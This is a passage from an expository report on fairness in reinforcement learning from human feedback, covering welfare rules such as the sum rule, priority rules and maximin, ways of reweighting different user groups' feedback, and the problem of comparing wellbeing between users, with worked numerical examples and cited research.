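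Elle found a clearer problem in a second part of the audit, which used a test where a model chooses between a stereotyped answer, an unstereotyped answer and "unknown". One question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The models varied widely in overall accuracy, but all of them did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women or Hispanic people. This is evidence that reward models can favour prejudiced answers about a disadvantaged group. The test does not measure how well a chatbot trained on those rewards would answer a disabled person's own questions. Most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

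Telling a reward model which group a user belongs to did not reliably bring its scores closer to that group's opinions in Elle's tests. Elle tried adding a short description of a person from the group, instructing the model to answer as a member of the group, and adding a survey question and answer that revealed membership. Most models matched the group's opinions better without any of these additions. On the stereotype questions, the additions made some models more likely to reward a stereotyped answer. A reward model that has learned one set of preferences from pooled comparisons does not seem to contain a separate set for each group that a prompt can bring out.

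## How would each rule reweight users' feedback?

A developer who wants training to follow one of the three rules must decide how much weight to give each user's feedback. Each rule implies a set of weights, which take one line of calculus to derive. Except under the sum rule, the weights depend on how well off each user currently is, so they change during training.

### The weight is the slope of the curve

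Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the language model that training adjusts. Each user's wellbeing u depends on θ, because θ determines which replies the user gets. The sum rule and the priority rule both score a policy as

W(θ) = Σ g(u(θ)),

where g is a straight line for the sum rule and the bending curve from the first section for the priority rule. Training moves θ in small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is the gradient, written ∇W, and by the chain rule

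∇W = Σ g′(u) ∇u.

For each user, ∇u is the change in θ that would raise that user's wellbeing fastest, and g′(u) is the slope of the curve at their current wellbeing. The best overall step is therefore the sum of these changes, each weighted by that user's slope.

In the γ family, the slope is u^(−γ), the welfare weight from the first section. In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) derive the same expression for control systems that serve many users at once, such as traffic lights. They note that the method works for any welfare function that has a slope.

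Under policy A, the eight majority users are at 80 and the two minority users are at 20, so the minority users' share of the total weight is

2 × 20^(−γ) / (2 × 20^(−γ) + 8 × 80^(−γ)) = 4^γ / (4^γ + 4).

The table gives this share for all three policies.

| Rule | At A (80 and 20) | At B (74 and 36) | At C (45 and 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule (γ = 0) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| γ = 0.5 | 33% | 26% | 21% |
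| γ = 1 (Nash product) | 50% | 34% | 22% |
| γ = 2 | 80% | 51% | 24% |
| γ = 10 | over 99.9% | 99.7% | 45% |
| Maximin | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the sum rule, minority users have 20% of the weight because they are 20% of the users. Every priority rule gives them more than 20% at A, and the extra weight shrinks as the gap between the groups closes.

Rank-weighted sums instead give each person the weight attached to their place in the order, as Zimmer and colleagues show. With the first section's weights of 10 down to 1, the two minority users together have 19 of the 55 points, or 35% of the total weight, under all three policies.

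### How the weights change during training

The weights determine how much a unit of wellbeing counts for each user, but the policy that training produces also depends on which changes are possible. Suppose the developers can train any policy between A and B, with users' wellbeing changing steadily from one to the other. Each step towards B takes 1.5 units from majority users for every unit it gives to minority users. A step is worth taking as long as a minority user's welfare weight is more than 1.5 times a majority user's.

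At γ = 0.5 this ratio is 2 at policy A, so training moves towards B. The ratio falls to 1.5 when majority users are at 75 and minority users at 33.3, and training stops there, five-sixths of the way to B. At γ = 1 the ratio is still 2.06 at B, so training reaches B. It stops there because moving towards C would take 29 units from majority users for every unit gained. Under the sum rule the ratio is always 1, so training stays at A.

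A developer who calculated the weights at the start and never updated them could get a very different result. At γ = 3, a minority user's weight at A is 64 times a majority user's. If that ratio stayed fixed, even the exchange from B to C would look worthwhile. Training would then end at C, the policy that maximin favours, although the developer had chosen a much milder rule. But the correct ratio at B is only about 9, and the priority rule with γ = 3 ranks B well above C.

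Maximin instead gives the minority users all the weight for as long as they are worst off, even at C, where the gap is only 5 units. If training closed the gap, a tiny further step could leave the majority users worst off and shift all the weight to them, and the next step could shift it back. Rank-weighted sums have a milder form of this problem. In the example, the minority's share of the weight would drop from 35% to 5% as soon as the two groups changed places.

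Developers can apply welfare weights in the comparisons that train the reward model, in the objective that trains the policy, or in the choice among candidate replies when someone uses the model.

### Weighting the comparisons

The least disruptive option is to keep a single reward model and multiply each comparison's term in the loss by the welfare weight of the person who made it. In the previous section's example, 90% of the majority's comparisons and 10% of the minority's favoured reply 1 over reply 2. The minority supplied 20% of the comparisons, and the pooled reward gap was 1.05 in favour of reply 1. If users have the levels of wellbeing they have under policy A, the welfare weights change the gap as follows.

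| Rule | Minority's share of the weight | Predicted chance of preferring reply 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| γ = 0.5 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| γ = 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| γ = 2 | 80% | 0.26 | −1.05 |
| Maximin | 100% | 0.10 | −2.20 |

At γ = 1 the reward model scores the replies equally, and at γ = 2 it favours the minority's choice as strongly as it favoured the majority's before reweighting.

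These figures assume that everyone makes the same number of comparisons. If each minority user makes half as many as a majority user, weighting their comparisons by 4 raises the minority's share to 33% instead of 50%. The developer therefore has to divide each person's weight by the number of comparisons that person made, or people who rarely give feedback will still lose influence.

Even with that correction, the result is a vote in which some people have more votes than others. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare pooled training to a lottery that picks a rater. Welfare weights change each rater's odds of being picked, but they don't add information about how much each question matters.

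Suppose users ask the chatbot about a playlist and about an application for housing aid, and the groups split on both pairs of replies as in the table. On both questions, reply 1 is worth an average of 0.1 units more than reply 2 to majority users. To each minority user, reply 2 is worth 0.01 units more on the playlist question and 5 units more on the housing question. The sum rule favours reply 1 for the playlist, by 0.8 to 0.02, and reply 2 for the housing application, by 10 to 0.8. Priority rules with γ of 1 or 2 favour the same replies.

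No reweighting of the comparisons can produce this pair of answers. The comparisons split the same way on both questions, so the reward model gives both the same gap, which is 1.05 if the minority has 20% of the weight, 0 at 50% and −1.05 at 80%. Any weighting therefore gets at least one of the housing and playlist questions wrong. Reweighting can match maximin, which favours the minority's choice on both questions for as long as minority users are worst off, by giving those users all the weight.

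Reweighting also doesn't remove the worst case from the previous section, in which the shortfall in total welfare has no limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can happen whatever the odds in the lottery, unless the designer cares about only one person. They did not find it in people's real choices, so reweighted comparisons may do tolerably well in practice, but they don't implement the priority rule.

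### Weighting the groups' rewards

The alternative is to keep the groups' feedback apart until it is time to train the policy. The procedure has six steps.

1. Label every comparison with the group of the person who made it.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons.
3. Have the current policy answer a sample of prompts, score the replies with each group's reward model, and use the average score as an estimate of that group's level.
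4. Calculate the weights. Under the sum rule, a group's weight is its share of users. Under a priority rule, it is that share multiplied by the group's level to the power −γ. Under maximin, the lowest group has a weight of 1 and every other group has 0.
5. Adjust the policy slightly to raise the weighted sum of the groups' rewards, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.
6. Return to step 3, because the groups' levels have changed.

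Under the sum rule, the weights never change, so the developer can combine the groups' rewards once and train as usual.

In the worked pair, separate reward models have gaps of 2.20 for the majority and −2.20 for the minority. With the weights at policy A, the combined gap is 1.32 under the sum rule, 0 at γ = 1 and −1.32 at γ = 2, close to the results of reweighting the comparisons. The two methods differ more when the minority has a stronger preference. If minority users chose reply 2 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, their gap would be −9.21 and the combined gap under the sum rule would be −0.08. Reply 2 would then score higher even without any priority for the worse off, whereas the pooled model with the same 20% share would still score reply 1 higher by 0.94.

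This improvement still relies on consistency to indicate how much is at stake. If people were equally consistent about the playlist and the housing application, separate reward models would treat the two alike, and the developer would need another kind of feedback, such as ratings, to tell them apart.

Step 2 is difficult for small groups because they supply little data. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons, which it treats as effectively the majority's model. It then trains a separate copy further on each minority group's comparisons, so each copy can reuse what the groups have in common.

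Step 3 causes a subtler problem, because random errors in the estimated levels make the weights too high on average. Suppose the minority's true level is 20, but a small sample is equally likely to put it at 10 or 30. At γ = 1, the correct weight is 1/20, or 0.05, while the average of 1/10 and 1/30 is 0.067, a third too high. At γ = 2, the average weight is more than twice the correct one. This happens even though the estimated level is right on average, because the weight rises more steeply below 20 than it falls above it.

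In *Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, Bai, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2021) study a general version of this training loop, in which the designer maximises any concave function of several parties' long-run rewards. In each round, their algorithm uses one sample of the policy's behaviour to estimate those rewards and a second, independent sample to estimate the direction of the policy update. They prove an upper bound on the bias in that direction that is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the data halves the bound. With enough data, the algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best possible policy, but the proof relies on smoothness assumptions that a large language model may not satisfy.

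The size of the weights also matters in step 5. At γ = 2 they are 1/400 for a minority user and 1/6,400 for a majority user, so the rewards would be tiny compared with the penalty on drift and the policy would hardly change. Dividing each weight by the total solves this. Aouad and colleagues show, for linear utilities, that multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number doesn't change the range of policies a developer can reach by adjusting the penalty, so only the ratio between the weights affects that range.

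Under the sum rule, a reward model that happened to use numbers ten times as large for only the minority would give the minority ten times the influence. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the Nash product avoids this problem. The minority's weight would be a tenth as large because its level would be ten times as high, but each change in the policy would also affect its scores ten times as much, so the effects cancel.

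A developer who wants to compare several values of γ may not need a full training run for each. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) shows how to compute a policy for a combined objective with almost no further training, if the developer has already trained the best policy for each objective separately. In the simplest case, where the combined objective is a weighted sum, the developer raises each policy's probability for a reply to the power of that objective's weight, multiplies the results together, and rescales these products to add up to 1 across all replies.

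### A floor instead of a curve

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another way to set the weights, in which the designer maximises the weighted sum of people's welfare subject to a floor below which nobody may fall. They prove that this is equivalent to maximising a sum with adjusted weights, where extra weight is added only for people who would otherwise fall below the floor. The designer chooses the floor, and solving the optimisation gives the extra weights.

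In the running example, if policies in between are also available, a floor of 30 would produce levels of 76.25 for majority users and 30 for minority users. A minority user's adjusted weight would be 1.5 times a majority user's, which is the rate at which moving towards B exchanges one group's wellbeing for the other's. The ratio is the same for any floor between 20 and 36. A floor of 38 requires moving from B towards C, and the ratio jumps to 29. A designer who thinks only about the floor could easily miss how much raising it from 36 to 38 would lower majority users' wellbeing.

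Setting the floor at its highest achievable value, 40 here, gives the maximin result. A floor is therefore a compromise between the sum rule and maximin that doesn't need a value of γ. Unlike a priority rule, it gives no extra weight to someone just above the floor, however far they are below everyone else.

### A compromise that pooling misses

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, an early theoretical study of training from several groups' feedback that they have since revised, use a small example to explain why the groups' labels matter. Two parties of equal size disagree about three options. The first party values A at 1, B at ½ and C at 0. The second values A at 0, B at ½ and C at 1. (These options are unrelated to policies A, B and C in the running example.)

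When the comparisons are pooled, every pair of options splits 50–50. For example, the first party picks A over B in 62% of cases and the second picks B over A in 62% of cases, so on average A is picked over B half the time. The pooled reward model gives all three options the same score, so chance may decide which one the policy settles on. If it settles on A or C, one party gets nothing. With separate rewards, maximin selects B because its lowest value is ½, while the lowest value for A and C is 0. The Nash product also selects B, because the product of its values is ¼, compared with 0 for A and C.

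The sum rule also ranks the three options equally, with a total of 1 for each, so the example counts against pooling only for someone who already cares about inequality. If both parties valued the compromise, B, at 0.4 instead of ½, the pooled model and the sum rule would rank A and C above B, but the Nash product and maximin would still rank B first. If both valued B at 0.6, the pooled model and all three rules would rank it first.

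A policy could also avoid the problem by picking A half the time and C half the time, which gives each party ½ on average. Zhong and colleagues exclude this by considering only policies that always give the same reply to the same prompt. Whether this lottery is as fair as the compromise depends on when we judge how well off people are, which a later section discusses.

Their own method has two stages. It first estimates all the parties' rewards together. It assumes that everyone's preferences depend on the same few underlying features of a reply and that parties differ only in how much each feature matters to them. Comparisons from every party then help to identify the features, and each party's own comparisons determine its weights. The method also calculates a margin of error for each party's reward.

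In the second stage, it scores each candidate policy using the least favourable rewards within these margins, then chooses the policy with the highest resulting welfare. This lowers the score of a policy that looks good for a party only because few comparisons cover the relevant replies. Zhong and colleagues develop this method fully for the Nash product and show that the sum rule and maximin fit the same framework.

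Caution can give a poorly documented group more weight. Suppose the minority's level at policy A is 20 with a margin of 10, and the majority's is 80 with a margin of 2. Subtracting the margins gives cautious levels of 10 and 78, which at γ = 1 raise the minority's share of the weight from 50% to 66%. But the same caution counts against any new policy whose benefits to the minority are uncertain, so each proposed improvement needs stronger evidence.

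Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy falls short of the best one by no more than a constant times

C* × √[(r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n].

Here n is the number of comparisons from each party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features that describe a reply, and r is the smaller number of underlying features that matter. C* is small when the comparisons cover the replies that the best policy would give. The middle term shrinks as more parties join, because every party's comparisons help identify the underlying features. If parties supply different numbers of comparisons, n is the smallest of those numbers, so the party with the fewest comparisons limits the guarantee.

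The same bound holds for the sum rule, the Nash product and maximin. In theory, choosing a more egalitarian rule doesn't greatly increase the amount of feedback a developer must collect, though the constants hidden in the bound may differ. The Nash product also requires every party's level to be positive. Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to make all the levels positive, and they acknowledge that a different constant could change the policy. For example, adding 100 to every level at policy A would lower the minority's share at γ = 1 from 50% to 27%.

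The researchers tested the method in a simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, three prompts and nine possible replies to each. Half the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the others. One version of pooled training counted every comparison equally, and another gave every party the same total weight. Both fell well short of the best Nash welfare, and the shortfall persisted as comparisons per party rose from 150 to 3,000. Fitting each party's reward separately improved with more data, but less than the joint method did. This supports the argument that correcting the balance of votes is not enough, although the researchers built the simulated parties to disagree in a way a single reward model could not represent.

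Zhong and colleagues' framework counts each party equally, whatever its size, which they describe as a normative choice. If the majority and minority in the running example were two parties, the minority would have 50% of the weight under the sum rule and 80% at γ = 1, compared with 20% and 50% when every user counts equally. A developer who wants to count people has to multiply by group size, as in step 4 above. The framework's guarantees also assume honest feedback. Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that people may do better by misreporting their preferences under procedures of this kind, and a rule that gives more weight to groups with low wellbeing gives groups a reason to appear badly served.

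### Choosing among candidate replies

A developer can also apply the rule when someone uses the language model, without changing the model itself. Bakker and colleagues had their model write 16 candidate statements for each group of participants, then showed the group the one that scored highest on a welfare function. This method needs no gradients or welfare weights, because the welfare function ranks the finished candidates directly, as it ranked policies A, B and C in the first section.

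The parameter γ is then a single number that is easy to change. Bakker and colleagues varied it at random during training so that the system would work with any value. But when they compared several welfare functions, they found no reliable difference in people's agreement.

Maximin can only choose from the candidate statements, so if all 16 reflect the majority's opinion, it will pick the one that the minority dislikes least. The method also compares people only by how they fare on the current question. A disadvantaged user who is fairly happy with a statement about speed limits gets no priority over a wealthy user who hates it. In the previous method, each group's level is at least an average of its rewards over many prompts.

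In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) apply maximin more often, while the model is still writing. The model proposes several versions of the next block of text. For each version, separately trained predictors estimate how the finished reply would score on objectives such as helpfulness and safety. The algorithm starts with equal weights, shifts weight step by step towards the objective that is doing worst, and keeps the version with the best weighted score. The objectives are qualities of a reply, not groups of users, but the calculation would be the same if each predictor estimated one group's reward.

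Their analysis also bears on the sudden jumps in maximin's weights. With a penalty on drift from the reference model, the weights settle where the expected scores on the different objectives are equal, so several objectives can share the weight. Most of it goes to a single objective when rewards count for a lot relative to the penalty, and it spreads out when they count for little. The 100% figures for maximin in the first table therefore apply while one group is clearly the lowest, but a practical algorithm may divide the weight once the groups are level.

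*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses maximin to guide a search through possible statements. It prompts a language model with each participant's opinion in turn, measures how surprising the proposed statement is to the model, and judges the statement by the worst result. This method doesn't require training any reward models, but it measures how predictable a statement is to a language model, which is very different from how well a participant's life goes.

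### High prediction error is not low wellbeing

Some methods that give extra weight to neglected groups look like the priority rule or maximin but respond to something else. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from direct preference optimisation, the one-stage method from the first section, and try to make the loss as small as possible for the group with the highest loss. Each time the algorithm draws a comparison from a group, it updates that group's weight:

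new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss × N / N_group).

Here η sets the speed of adjustment, N is the total number of comparisons, and N_group is the number from that group. The last factor compensates for the algorithm drawing from small groups less often. Groups gain weight when the model predicts their choices badly, and the policy adjusts more to them.

In the worked pair, the pooled model's average loss is 0.41 on the majority's comparisons and 1.24 on the minority's. If one set of scores has to serve everyone, raising the minority's weight narrows this gap, and at 50% both groups have a loss of 0.69. The priority rule with γ = 1 coincidentally gives the minority the same 50% share under policy A, but that share depends on their wellbeing and would fall to 34% under policy B. The weight that equalizes loss would stay at 50% if their wellbeing rose, and would be the same even if they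 were wealthy investors.

(Ramesh and colleagues soften the conflict by adding the group's name to the prompt, so that the model can learn a different answer for each group. This helps only if the system knows which group a user belongs to.)

A group can also have a high loss because its members don't much mind which reply they get. If a group splits 60 to 40 between two replies, the lowest average loss a model can reach is 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a group that splits 90 to 10. The update would keep moving weight to the nearly indifferent group even after the model had learned its preferences exactly. A very disadvantaged group would get little weight if its preferences were easy to predict.

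The two approaches can still agree. A group whose preferences the model predicts badly will probably get worse replies, and improving those replies may help its members a good deal if they are also badly off. Prediction error is also more practical to use, because developers can measure it from the comparisons they already have, without estimating anyone's wellbeing.

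## Can wellbeing be compared between users well enough to apply the rules?

The calculations so far put every user's wellbeing on one scale from 0 to 100. They assume that a majority user at 80 is better off than a minority user at 20, and that a 16-point gain benefits both equally. Developers have no way to measure wellbeing on such a scale, and particular measurement errors affect some rules more than others.

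### What each rule requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison: level comparisons (who is better off), unit comparisons (whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss), and zero comparisons (whether someone's wellbeing is above or below zero). The economist Amartya Sen made these differences precise in 1970 by asking which changes to the wellbeing numbers preserve the information in them. Such changes should not affect which outcome is best.

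Maximin needs only comparable levels of wellbeing. If a developer replaced everyone's wellbeing with its square root, the worst-off user would still be the worst off, and maximin would still select policy C. The sum rule would switch from A to B, because it depends on the size of gains and losses. It doesn't need comparable levels, so adding 60 to each minority user's number under every policy wouldn't change its choice. All three totals would rise by 120, and A would still have the highest.

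Priority rules need to compare both levels and gains, since a user's level determines how much extra weight a gain receives. The γ family also needs a meaningful zero, because its weights depend on the ratio between two people's levels. Adding 100 to everyone's number would change the ratio between a user at 80 and a user at 20 from 4 to 1.5.

The table applies two changes to the running example. Doubling the minority users' numbers corrects for a unit that was twice as large for them as for everyone else. Adding 100 to everyone's numbers moves the zero point of the scale.

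| Rule | Original numbers | Minority's numbers doubled | 100 added to everyone's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | A | B | A |
| γ = 0.5 (square roots) | B | B | A |
| γ = 1 (Nash product) | B | B | A |
| Maximin | C | B | C |

Doubling the minority users' numbers puts them at 40 under A, 72 under B and 80 under C. The total is then higher under B (736) than under A (720). The lowest level is also higher under B (72) than under C (45), where majority users are now worse off than minority users. If everyone's original number instead rises by 100, the sum of the square roots is higher under A (129.2) than under B (128.9).

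Much smaller errors can change the result. The sum rule switches to B if the minority's true numbers are more than 1.5 times the original ones, and maximin switches at 1.25 times. Moving the zero by 12 points is enough to switch the square-root rule from B to A.

The Nash product still selects B after the doubling because changing each person's unit separately does not affect its ranking. This only works if wellbeing is always positive. *Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel, 2023) gives a short proof of a theorem by Tsui and Weymark that covers negative values. If negative values are allowed, and a continuous ranking is unaffected by separate rescaling and favours any change that benefits everyone, then one person's wellbeing must decide the ranking. The Nash product therefore needs no common unit, but each person's zero must be set correctly.

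### Why a compromise needs more information

A compromise between the sum rule and maximin needs more information about wellbeing than either of them does. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) survey the main theorems in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. Suppose a rule for at least three people ignores their names, favours any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, disregards people whom the choice does not affect, and does not always side with the better-off person in a conflict between two people. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if only levels of wellbeing can be compared between people, such a rule must be leximin, the tie-breaking version of maximin.

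Deschamps and Gevers showed in 1978 that making units comparable as well allows only one more kind of rule, which ranks outcomes by total wellbeing whenever the totals differ. No prioritarian rule qualifies, so a developer who can compare both levels and units between users, but has no meaningful zero or fixed unit, is left with the two extremes.

A meaningful zero makes the γ family available. A fixed unit instead makes available the Kolm–Pollak rules, which score an outcome as

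W = − Σ e^(−κu),

where κ (kappa) sets the inequality aversion. These rules also give more weight to the worse off, but the weights depend on the difference between two people's levels instead of the ratio. At κ = 0.01, B is the best of the three policies, and adding 100 to everyone's wellbeing changes nothing. But if the developer expresses the same wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10 and forgets to adjust κ, A becomes the best.

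The zero is hard to choose. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, count choosing a scale with a meaningful zero as one of the normative choices that the γ family requires. Philosophers often place zero at a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, argues that this makes the family unworkable, because some lives may be below zero, where the square root and the logarithm are undefined. Even the possibility of such lives is a problem when outcomes are uncertain, because an average over possible outcomes is undefined if any one of them is.

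A developer could avoid negative numbers by placing zero at the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that there is one, since for any bad life it seems possible to imagine one with more suffering. The developer could instead place zero at the lowest level that any available policy would produce, but then adding a policy that nobody wants can change which of the others is best. In Nebel's example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit of wellbeing or give Bob alone 3. With zero at their current level, helping both is better under the square-root rule, by 2 to 1.73. If a third policy would make both of them 100 units worse off, zero drops by 100 and giving Bob 3 units becomes better, by 20.15 to 20.10.

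Nebel concludes that we should reject the γ family but not the idea of priority. He proposes that a welfare rule apply to real amounts of wellbeing, such as 20 "utils", rather than to bare numbers. Changing the unit would then change the rule's constants too, as converting metres to kilometres does in a law of physics. This would fix the problem with κ, but a developer would still have to find a real amount of wellbeing to use as the unit.

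### Why reward scores don't supply the comparisons

Training a separate reward model for each group does not provide the missing numbers. Each model scores every reply, but the comparisons that train it contain no information about levels. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that shifting the rewards by any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the shift cancels however many comparisons are collected.

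For example, suppose the average reward is 3 for the majority and 1 for the minority. Maximin gives the minority all the weight. If we add 3 to every score from the minority's reward model, the minority's average becomes 4 and maximin gives the majority all the weight. Both versions of the model predict every comparison equally well, so we cannot learn from the data which group is worse off. The fixed constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every party's rewards is therefore an assumption about levels, not something they learn from feedback.

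The sum rule needs only differences, so it looks safer. But the size of a difference in reward also depends on how noisy people's choices are. A more general version of the Bradley–Terry formula is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ((u₁ − u₂) / s),

where u₁ and u₂ are the true values of the replies to the person and s measures the noise in that person's choices. Standard training sets s to 1 for everyone. If a group has 2.2 units at stake and a noise level of 1, its members pick the better reply 90% of the time. A group with 4.4 units at stake and a noise level of 2 does exactly the same. The reward models give both groups a gap of 2.2, so the second group's gain looks half as large as it is. This is the error that doubling the minority's numbers corrected in the table.

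Noise can differ between groups for reasons unrelated to stakes. People who are in a hurry, or reading in a second language, will probably choose less consistently. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with individual questions. A comparison can be hard because the replies are about equally good or because the important difference is hidden, and the standard model gives both a small gap in reward. Two answers about a medicine might differ only in the dose, and most patients would struggle to choose between them, however much depended on the answer. The paper also shows that when attention is limited in this way, the fitted model can rank replies wrongly even if the majority is right about every pair.

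According to *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), any algorithm that trains on human feedback of this kind will miss the average reward of some population by an arbitrarily large margin. Researchers therefore need further assumptions, not just a better algorithm. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, assume that one "outside option" is worth exactly 0 to every user, which sets a common zero, and that the noise in everyone's choices has the same distribution, which sets a common unit. These assumptions are convenient for studying how to recover the average, but they would conceal a real difference in how much groups have at stake.

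### Ways to put users on a common scale

One common remedy is to score each user's worst option 0 and their best option 1. In the running example, a majority user then scores 1 under A, 0.83 under B and 0 under C, while a minority user scores 0, 0.8 and 1. The totals are 8 for A, 8.2 for B and 2 for C, so the sum rule selects B, as do maximin and the Nash product.

This method assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake between their best and worst options. It favours people for whom the chatbot matters little, because someone who uses it to choose films gets the same range of scores as someone who uses it to apply for housing aid. If the developer rescales the scores separately for each pair of replies, the result is even further from the sum rule, because everyone gives 1 to the reply they prefer and 0 to the other, and adding up the scores is the same as counting votes.

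The results also depend on which options are on the list. Suppose the developer adds a policy D that puts majority users at 45 and minority users at 0. Nobody would choose D, but it doubles the range of the minority's wellbeing, from 20 points to 40, and so halves their influence on the other choices. As a result, A now beats B, the minority's preferred policy, by 9 to 8.4.

Equalising the variance of each user's scores across the options is less sensitive to a single extreme score, but here the sum rule still selects B without policy D and A with it. Applied to reward scores, this method treats any overall difference in steepness between groups as noise. This helps groups whose members chose hastily or found the replies hard to judge, but it is unfair to a group that really does have more at stake on most questions, because rescaling also removes the evidence of that.

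#### Gains over a reference policy

A third remedy is to measure how much better each user does than under some reference policy, such as the model before its latest round of training. The reward for the reference policy's reply contains the same unknown constant as the reward for the new reply, so subtracting one reward from the other removes it. This gives all users a common zero without new data, but not a common unit.

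Comparing users by their gains over a reference policy assumes that they were all equally well off under it. Suppose the reference policy put majority users at 60 and minority users at 10. Policy B then raises the majority by 14, to 74, and the minority by 26, to 36. Maximin applied to gains would treat the majority as worst off because it gained less, even though it is still better off than the minority. It would select B instead of C, because C leaves the majority worse off than under the reference policy.

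This method favors people who started out well off, because it ignores their existing advantage. Some developers might accept that because they think they are responsible only for the changes their model makes. But this is a moral position about whose disadvantage matters, and a developer shouldn't adopt it just because the constants cancel.

#### Anchored ratings

Developers could also ask users to rate replies on a scale that describes each point. For example, 3 might mean that a reply saved the user an hour and 5 that it saved a day. Such ratings can record how much a reply matters, and the descriptions give different users a shared reference point. The method assumes that users interpret the descriptions the same way and answer honestly.

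The choice of anchor favours some people over others. An hour probably matters more to someone with two jobs than to someone with plenty of free time, but the scale treats their hours as equal. Anchors based on money are similarly biased against poor people, for whom a given amount usually matters more. The top of the scale also limits what people can report. If the highest rating means that a reply saved the user a day, users cannot record that it prevented an eviction.

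#### Direct measures of wellbeing

A developer could instead try to measure how well users' lives are going. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, describe a person's situation as a combination of attributes, such as income, health and leisure, and the person's preferences about those attributes. A wellbeing measure assigns a number to each combination. They favour measures that respect people's preferences, but only after correcting any that are inconsistent or based on misinformation. This correction matters for chatbots because people may approve of flattering or false replies.

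These measures could help estimate levels of wellbeing, but they need personal information that comparisons don't contain and some users won't want to disclose. They are also too coarse to show how a single reply affects someone's wellbeing. A developer might therefore use them to set the welfare weights and use ratings to estimate the gains from particular replies. The weights at policy A would require only a rough estimate of how well off each group is, but the developer would still need a common unit for the gains.

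Asking people how satisfied they are with their lives is simpler, but people who have adapted to hardship may report high satisfaction. Suppose minority users in the running example report levels 60 points higher than the original ones: 80 under A, 96 under B and 100 under C. The sum rule, every priority rule and maximin would then select A, the policy under which the minority is worst off. Conversely, people used to luxury may report low satisfaction when they have to do without it, and a rule that gives priority to low reports would give them extra weight.

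Whether this counts as a measurement error depends on what wellbeing is. If it is how someone's life feels to them, a person who has adapted to poverty may be right to report that they are doing well. If it also includes health, security or opportunities, the report leaves out part of what matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do and be, may allow comparisons that are easier to test and less morally problematic. A measure of resources would not rise just because someone got used to having little, but it could overestimate the wellbeing of a disabled person who needs more resources to live equally well.

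### Is there a fact to measure?

Sceptics think that all these methods try to measure something that doesn't exist or that nobody could ever detect. The economist William Stanley Jevons gave the classic version of this argument in the nineteenth century, in a passage that Narens and Luce (1983) quote: "Every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". One person's feelings might be a thousand times as intense as another's. But if all of that person's feelings were more intense by the same proportion, the balance between their motives would be unchanged, so they would make the same choices and we could never discover the difference. On this view, we could never have evidence about whether to double the minority's numbers in the table.

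Economists have not been consistent about whether wellbeing can be compared between people. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) observe that students in a typical microeconomics course are taught that it is meaningless to ask whether one person's sacrifice is worth another's benefit. Yet public economists use welfare functions that add up different people's utilities.

Adler and Decancq reply to the sceptic with what they call the Same History Principle, under which two people with the same attributes and preferences are equally well off. This allows at least some comparisons of levels of wellbeing, and also of gains. If we can say that one change would benefit Stacey more than a second change would, and Thom's situation before and after the second change would be the same as Stacey's, then we can say that Stacey would gain more from the first change than Thom would from the second.

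Jevons could object that two people might match in all these respects and still feel things with different intensity. The principle is more convincing if feelings are among the attributes, or if wellbeing consists in objective goods such as health. Even then, a developer has to trade off the interests of people who don't match. A poor student and a rich one differ in their attributes and often in their preferences, so ranking their levels of wellbeing requires a further judgement about what makes a life go well.

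Refusing to compare wellbeing between people severely limits how policies can be ranked. Blackorby and Bossert set out a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem for rankings based only on wellbeing. If neither levels nor units are comparable between people, any continuous ranking that favours every change that benefits everyone must follow a single person's wellbeing. A sceptic could instead rank one policy above another only when it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This rule can't rank A, B and C, because every switch between them harms one of the groups, and a developer who wants a single model for everyone still has to choose.

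Current training also makes this trade-off implicitly. As Zhong and colleagues note, pooling preferences involves a consequential normative decision, because the method for fitting the reward determines how conflicting preferences combine. A developer who treats the pooled scores as a measure of benefit to users is already comparing people, and in effect assumes that two people who choose equally consistently between two replies have the same amount at stake.

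This argument shows that objecting to comparisons of wellbeing is no reason to prefer pooled training to an explicit welfare rule, but not that anyone's comparisons of wellbeing are correct. A sceptic could still defend pooled training as a kind of vote, which makes no claim about wellbeing. The sceptic would then have to explain why people who submit more training comparisons should have more votes, and could no longer claim that the result is best for users overall.

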